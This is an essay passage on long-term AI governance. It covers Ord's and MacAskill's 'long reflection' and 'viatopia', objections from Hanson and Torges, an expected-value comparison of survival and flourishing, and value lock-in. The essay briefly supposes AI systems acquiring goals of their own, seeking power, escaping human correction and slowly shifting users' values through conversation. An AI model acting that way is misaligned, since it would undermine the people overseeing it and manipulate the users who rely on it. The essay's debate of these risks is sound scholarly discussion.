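The third summit, in London in 2023, found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", partly because nobody had shown it to be safe. Editing can still alter the wrong part of the genome or change only some of an embryo's cells, so a cautious regulator would refuse permission even if the public were enthusiastic. That makes it hard to tell how much the consensus condition has achieved. Its first real test will come when the safety problems are solved, and scientists and clinics have the most to gain by dropping it. A condition of public buy-in for superintelligence would also get its first real test once the safety problems were solved, with much more money at stake.

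Pressure to develop embryo editing was growing at the start of 2026. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study the technique, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among its backers. It promised to do only preliminary research until it could show that the method was safe. Dozens of countries prohibit the use of edited embryos for pregnancy, and no country is known to have licensed a clinic to do it. In May 2025, two scientific societies and an industry group for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year international moratorium. Anyone can tell when ten years have passed, whereas nobody has managed to measure "broad societal consensus".

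## Keeping the choice of values open for later

If nobody can measure a "broad societal consensus" on editing embryos, nobody will be able to confirm one on the purpose of civilisation any time soon. Some philosophers therefore want people to reach a safe position first and choose their values later. They would restrain dangerous technology now and delay irreversible steps until people know better what they want. In effect, they hold both the weak harm-first and the weak values-first views.

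### Ord's three phases

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, which he describes as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security?*). In the second phase, the Long Reflection, people work out which possible futures would be best. They act on what they have learned only in the third phase, perhaps by settling other solar systems.

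Ord's idea of safety covers more than survival. He counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, because each would lock humanity into a bad set of futures. The risk also has to be extremely low if the reflection is long. If the risk were one in 10,000 a year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 10,000 years. To keep the total risk over that period to about 1 per cent, the yearly risk would have to be one in a million.

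Ord estimates that the delay itself would sacrifice very little. Galaxies drift permanently out of reach every year, but the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever use. Ten thousand years of discussion would therefore lose about one part in 500,000.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the 2018 interviews in which William MacAskill introduced the idea. He imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He hoped that people with very different values could all support this plan, since each could expect to argue their case. He also thought it would be reckless to tell an obedient AI system to find out what is right and then do it. In his view, AI could supply arguments, but humans should make the judgements, or at most hand them over gradually.

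In MacAskill's version, humanity begins the reflection with far more intelligence at its disposal than it has today, so somebody has already built very powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone who thinks building superintelligence is itself the irreversible step that should wait. The sequence works only if people can build such systems before settling their values and still correct the systems afterwards, or if they reach safety by another route, such as a long ban.

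### Who would run a long reflection, and who could end it

The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that irreversible change is ordinary. Without anyone voting for it, millions of small choices can let a language die or make families smaller, and a society could undo such changes only with enormous difficulty. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts his argument that preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government with much more intrusive powers than are needed to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

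He also doubted that the period of debate would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending it required nine-tenths of humanity to agree, 11 per cent could keep it going forever. A fixed end date would prevent this, but whoever chose the date would have to guess how long the moral philosophy would take.

These objections are very strong against a plan to freeze everything, but much weaker against one that postpones a few enormous decisions. Hanson himself grants that people might slow change in limited areas for limited times. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 blog essay in favour of the idea, reports that Ord never intended an exact proposal and accepts that nobody could halt progress for a thousand years. A rule that nobody may yet settle other solar systems, or build an AI system that people can't correct, would not affect languages or families.

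*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that a society without growth or competition would get worse at thinking. Armies and companies that misunderstand the world tend to lose, which rewards people who reason well. Without such tests, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because doubting them carries a stigma. And if people can get richer only at others' expense, they will use moral arguments to compete for resources. The essay proposes that people reflect while the economy grows and humanity expands into space.

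The evidence for this is thin. The essay's historical case is Japan during its centuries of isolation, and war has often rewarded cruelty as well as accuracy. The point about growth is more convincing, but it applies only if the period of reflection stops growth, and a ban on superintelligence need not stop it.

For AI policy, the most serious problem is that people can't reach safety without making some of the choices they meant to postpone. EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises the criticism that eliminating almost all existential risk would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the subjects of the reflection. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, makes a similar objection, and doubts that moral philosophy can make progress in isolation from ordinary life. For example, an agency that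 had to stop anyone, anywhere, from secretly building a superintelligence might need permanent powers to search laboratories and data centres, and its founders would have to decide a good deal about liberty and security before the reflection began.

Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA also excerpts, explains why the plan offers less to people who care mainly about preventing suffering. A world where careful and compassionate people spend centuries reflecting has probably already avoided the worst outcomes. Most of the suffering Gloor expects would come from futures in which something went wrong before such people were in charge, and leaving moral questions to wise descendants helps least in those futures.

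### Reflection in months

Advocates now think the reflection could be much shorter, because they expect AI to do much of the thinking. MacAskill wrote in 2026 that it might not have to last very long in calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI will make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It argues that people still need the reflection, because if humans had spread through the galaxy a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

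Stefan Torges replied on 5 November 2026 in Forethought's *ForeWord* that AI can help people *learn* facts very quickly but can't do much to speed up *becoming*, the other thing people mean by reflection. Torges uses the word for a change in what a person values and how they decide.

Suppose an AI system simulates a thousand years of reflection by a woman who wants revenge on her brother, and reports that she would eventually forgive him. She now has an accurate prediction, but she still wants revenge. To forgive him, she would have to go through something like the experiences that changed her simulated self. She could instead let the AI system act on her simulated self's values, but she would then live in a world arranged to suit values she doesn't have. Different ways of simulating her reflection might also give different answers, and she would have to choose between them using her current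 values.

Torges concludes that people could finish reflecting on their values in months only by handing nearly all the reflection to AI. That may be too strict, since people sometimes change their values after hearing one good argument, and Torges accepts that AI could speed up the search for moral facts, if there are any. But if Torges is mostly right, a quick reflection would give a society only a report on what its citizens might one day agree about, not the shared conception of the good that defenders of the values-first view want.

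### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, a name that means roughly "by way of this place". In the essay Forethought published in January 2026, he compares aiming for viatopia to giving a teenager a good education before she knows what she wants to do, or to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness.

In its notes, the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 90 per cent chance of survival would qualify only if its expected value, given survival, was at least 56 per cent of that of the best feasible outcome (0.5 ÷ 0.9). An "outcome" includes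 a society's whole history, so someone who thinks nothing good can come of a coup may count even a paradise as a failure if a benevolent dictator seized power to create it.

Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the best outcomes are like. As a practical substitute, MacAskill adapts an idea from John Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which help a society whatever future its members aim for. He calls his list provisional. As a test of the list, the right-hand column of the table below shows who might not want each item.

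| Societal primary good | Who might not want it |
|---|---|
| Material abundance | A religious order that considers poverty good for the soul |
| Scientific knowledge and technological capability | Someone who expects new weapons to outweigh new cures |
| The ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Someone who thinks conflict brings out the best in people |
| The ability to gain from trade | A community that wants to remain self-sufficient |
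| Very low levels of catastrophic risk | Hardly anyone |

The last item is the most widely acceptable and is also what harm-first campaigners ask for. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a related objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that wealth and liberty are more useful for individualistic plans of life than for those that depend on a whole community living in a certain way. A rich, inventive and open society would suit a software engineer better than an Amish farmer, even if it left the farmer alone.

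MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and many futures should remain possible. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, so the arrangements themselves would not be left open for later.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, although nearly every generation's utopia has looked dreadful to later ones. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, have no overall destination and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, much as Popper recommended. He thinks this won't be enough during the AI transition because many huge problems will arrive together. For example, a government could speed up AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.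 He thinks protopians either can't say which is better or may choose short-term gains at the expense of the long term.

That criticism is partly unfair. A protopian who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone can easily name the most urgent problem, and will slow down. The criticism is stronger when the harms on each side are similarly serious, as they were for Ana and Ben.

But the list of societal primary goods doesn't settle that case either, because it includes both technological capability and low risk. The idea of viatopia adds the question of whether society could recover from each mistake. A society that delays AI can still build it later, but one that loses control of a superintelligence may never get another choice. This favours slowing down, which MacAskill recommends in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He thinks most leaders would dislike an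 economy that doubled every six months, which would mean 256-fold growth in a four-year presidential term.

Viatopians and protopians differ most clearly over problems that aren't yet hurting anyone, which a politician looking for the worst evil of the day would never address. For example, the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that claimed most of it could outgrow all its rivals without using force. MacAskill therefore suggests that new laws or treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement.

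MacAskill presented the viatopia essay as the first in a series about what society should aim for. According to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, he and Guive Assadi followed it two weeks later with *Beyond Existential Risk*, which criticises Nick Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. He then published several essays on international projects to build advanced AI.

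One reader of the viatopia essay objected that if "we" could discuss where to go, "we" would have done so already, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. A few months earlier, in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) had tried to answer this kind of doubt by considering what AI companies, governments and the public might each accept. Arel argues that most people are content once their main needs are met, so great abundance would make compromise easy. Arel also finds it encouraging that the heads of the leading companies signed the Asilomar principles, but the race that followed makes their signatures poor evidence that they would stop at a waystation.

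Charbel Raphael likes viatopia as a shared ambition but wouldn't rely on it alone. He would add a "protopia budget" for the most pressing problems and let small communities try out their own visions. He expects the shared ambition to be the hardest part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design.

### Whether preventing catastrophe is enough

A harm-first politician might ask why anyone should plan a waystation when the urgent task is to avoid disaster. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) replies with a calculation that multiplies humanity's chance of surviving this century by the value of the future it would get if it survived, measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future. "Surviving" here requires avoiding permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

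He illustrates this with numbers close to his own estimates. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the surviving future would be worth 10 per cent of the best, the expected value is 8 per cent. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving future ideal, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. Even improving the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the risk.

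The result depends entirely on the two inputs. The first two rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the others show how the conclusion can change.

| Chance of survival | Value of surviving future | Expected value | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from an ideal future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 8 points |
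| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 9.8 points | 1.8 points |

The lower input has more room for improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the last row if companies go ahead. MacAskill agrees in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

The third row is for people who think a free, peaceful and prosperous Earth would already be nearly as good as a future can be. MacAskill thinks they lack imagination. Medieval peasants dreamed of Cockaigne, a land with unlimited food, and might have mistaken a modern rich country for it, but people who live in one don't consider it perfect. His low figure of 10 per cent also depends on the best futures being many times better than a pleasant one. People with different conceptions of the good will disagree about that, so a parliament couldn't adopt the figure without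 taking a side.

Even someone who accepts MacAskill's figures can put survival first if it is easier to improve than the quality of the future. In his example, removing a tenth of the risk would add 0.2 points. Work on the quality of the future would add as much by closing 1/360 of the gap between the expected future and the ideal one. So survival is the better cause only if the same effort would remove a share of the risk more than 36 times as large as the share of the gap it would close. That is possible, because campaigners know what a law against building superintelligence would look like, while nobody knows how to make the far future even slightly wiser. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two causes are of roughly similar priority.

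He also argues that people neglect the quality of the future because they want so badly to survive. Judging by what Americans pay for safety, he estimates that together they would spend more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of everyone dying, but very few people worry about subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now. This neglect is a good reason for a philanthropist to look at the quality of the future, but a politician who needs a majority could decide to focus on survival instead.

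Saving a world may also do less good than the table suggests. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out that a world that only just escapes catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. If the expected value of such a future were only 5 per cent of the best future's value, removing all the risk would add 1 point instead of 2. But MacAskill leaves out some obvious reasons to prevent extinction, such as not wanting one's family to die.

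People could also secure survival first and improve the future afterwards, as long as nothing fixes its quality in the meantime. Suppose that later generations could raise the value of the surviving future from 10 to 40 per cent, but that there is a 30 per cent chance that its value is locked in at 10 per cent before they do. The surviving future is then worth 31 per cent on average (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10), and with an 80 per cent chance of survival the total is 24.8. Removing all the extinction risk would add 6.2 points, rather than the 2 it would add if the future's value were certain to stay at 10 per cent. Halving the chance of lock-in would add 3.6, so someone who puts survival first also has good reason to reduce that chance.

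### Who loses when options stay open

Keeping options open sounds neutral, since it postpones the choice between values. But people who want a particular option closed for good will lose.

Leo XIV is one of them, because a society that kept every future possible would have to keep humanity's replacement possible too. A father who wants his grandchildren to inherit an unquestioned faith would similarly object to a society that encourages everyone to reflect on their values. Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", which MacAskill mentions as a possible kind of viatopia, would let him join a community of believers. But it would also guarantee his children the right to leave, which he might consider the main threat to the faith he wants to pass on.

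Successionists also lose by waiting, but how much depends on their patience. By Ord's figure, a successionist who cares about the total value of the future would give up one part in five million by waiting a thousand years, while one who wants to see the successors in person would lose everything. In the discussion of his article, Hanson said he would prefer an unconstrained "Age of Em", a future economy run by computer copies of human brains, to a reflection that never ended.

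So this policy places a much heavier burden on people who want something soon, or want an option ruled out forever, than on people who want something very large eventually. Its defenders can reply that every policy burdens somebody, and that people who lose by this one can go on arguing, unlike those who lose by a permanent choice. That is a good reason to prefer openness, but it rests on a judgement that being able to reconsider is worth more than being settled, which many monks and married couples would reject for their own lives.

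Free movement wouldn't be a neutral test of which communities are best either. MacAskill has suggested that migration is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* gives the example of a slightly happier society that has no children and survives by taking immigrants from a society that does have children. A migration test would rank the childless society higher, although it couldn't exist by itself.

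### Values that settle by default

The harm-first view has a related weakness. While campaigners and legislators focus on preventing disasters, other people's decisions may lock in a society's values without causing anything that people would list as a harm.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill worried about the character of AI systems. Millions of people already ask these systems for advice about politics, morals and their private lives, and he expects the systems eventually to advise heads of state and do most of the world's work. People will leave more and more decisions to AI, and "a handful of AI companies" now determine how the systems make those decisions. Within those companies, only a few employees have the main responsibility for this. Their choices could set a precedent for the character of superintelligence.

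The change could be too slow for anyone to object. Suppose conversations with AI assistants led 1 per cent of the people who held some minority view to give it up each year, and nobody new took it up. The minority would shrink by 18 per cent in 20 years and by 39 per cent in 50. No assistant would have lied to or threatened anyone, and a regulator would find no victims.

Companies can't avoid this by building assistants without values. MacAskill accepts that an AI system with no vision of the good may be the safest, because it has no reason to seek power. But he suspects that a system trained on the writings of people with goals may acquire goals of its own, and nobody can predict which. An assistant that always does as its user asks also affects values, because it reinforces what the user already believes. MacAskill would prefer AI systems to have a few broadly acceptable aims and to help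 people reflect, without teaching them a moral theory. Someone would still have to decide which aims are broadly acceptable.

People who hold the harm-first view can answer by adding lock-in to their list of harms. They already oppose concentrated power, and a regime that nobody can remove is an obvious example of it. But some kinds of lock-in seem good. Few people would object if a society made it practically impossible to bring back slavery. To say which kinds are harmful, people have to judge what is worth making permanent, and that judgment depends on the disputed values.

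One of the 33 principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration from New Orleans is a political version of this idea. It opposes "societal lock-in", meaning AI development that would severely narrow humanity's future options or its control over its own future. Signatories have to accept much less than they would with viatopia, because they only have to oppose a loss of choice and don't have to want abundance or reflection. People as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could therefore sign without deciding what they would choose.

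The declaration's principle on legal personhood doesn't fit well with the lock-in principle, because it sets no date or condition for reconsidering. The prohibition on superintelligence is conditional, so it leaves that choice open. MacAskill puts the rights of AI systems among the questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, and would give any law on them an expiry date. A signatory who took the lock-in principle seriously might have to support a temporary rule on personhood instead of a permanent one.

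Expiry dates would also be a simple way to turn the principle into law. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

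Fixed expiry dates may work poorly during the AI transition, though. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a law with a 20-year term would stay in force through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that some laws could instead expire after the world's computers have performed a certain amount of computation.
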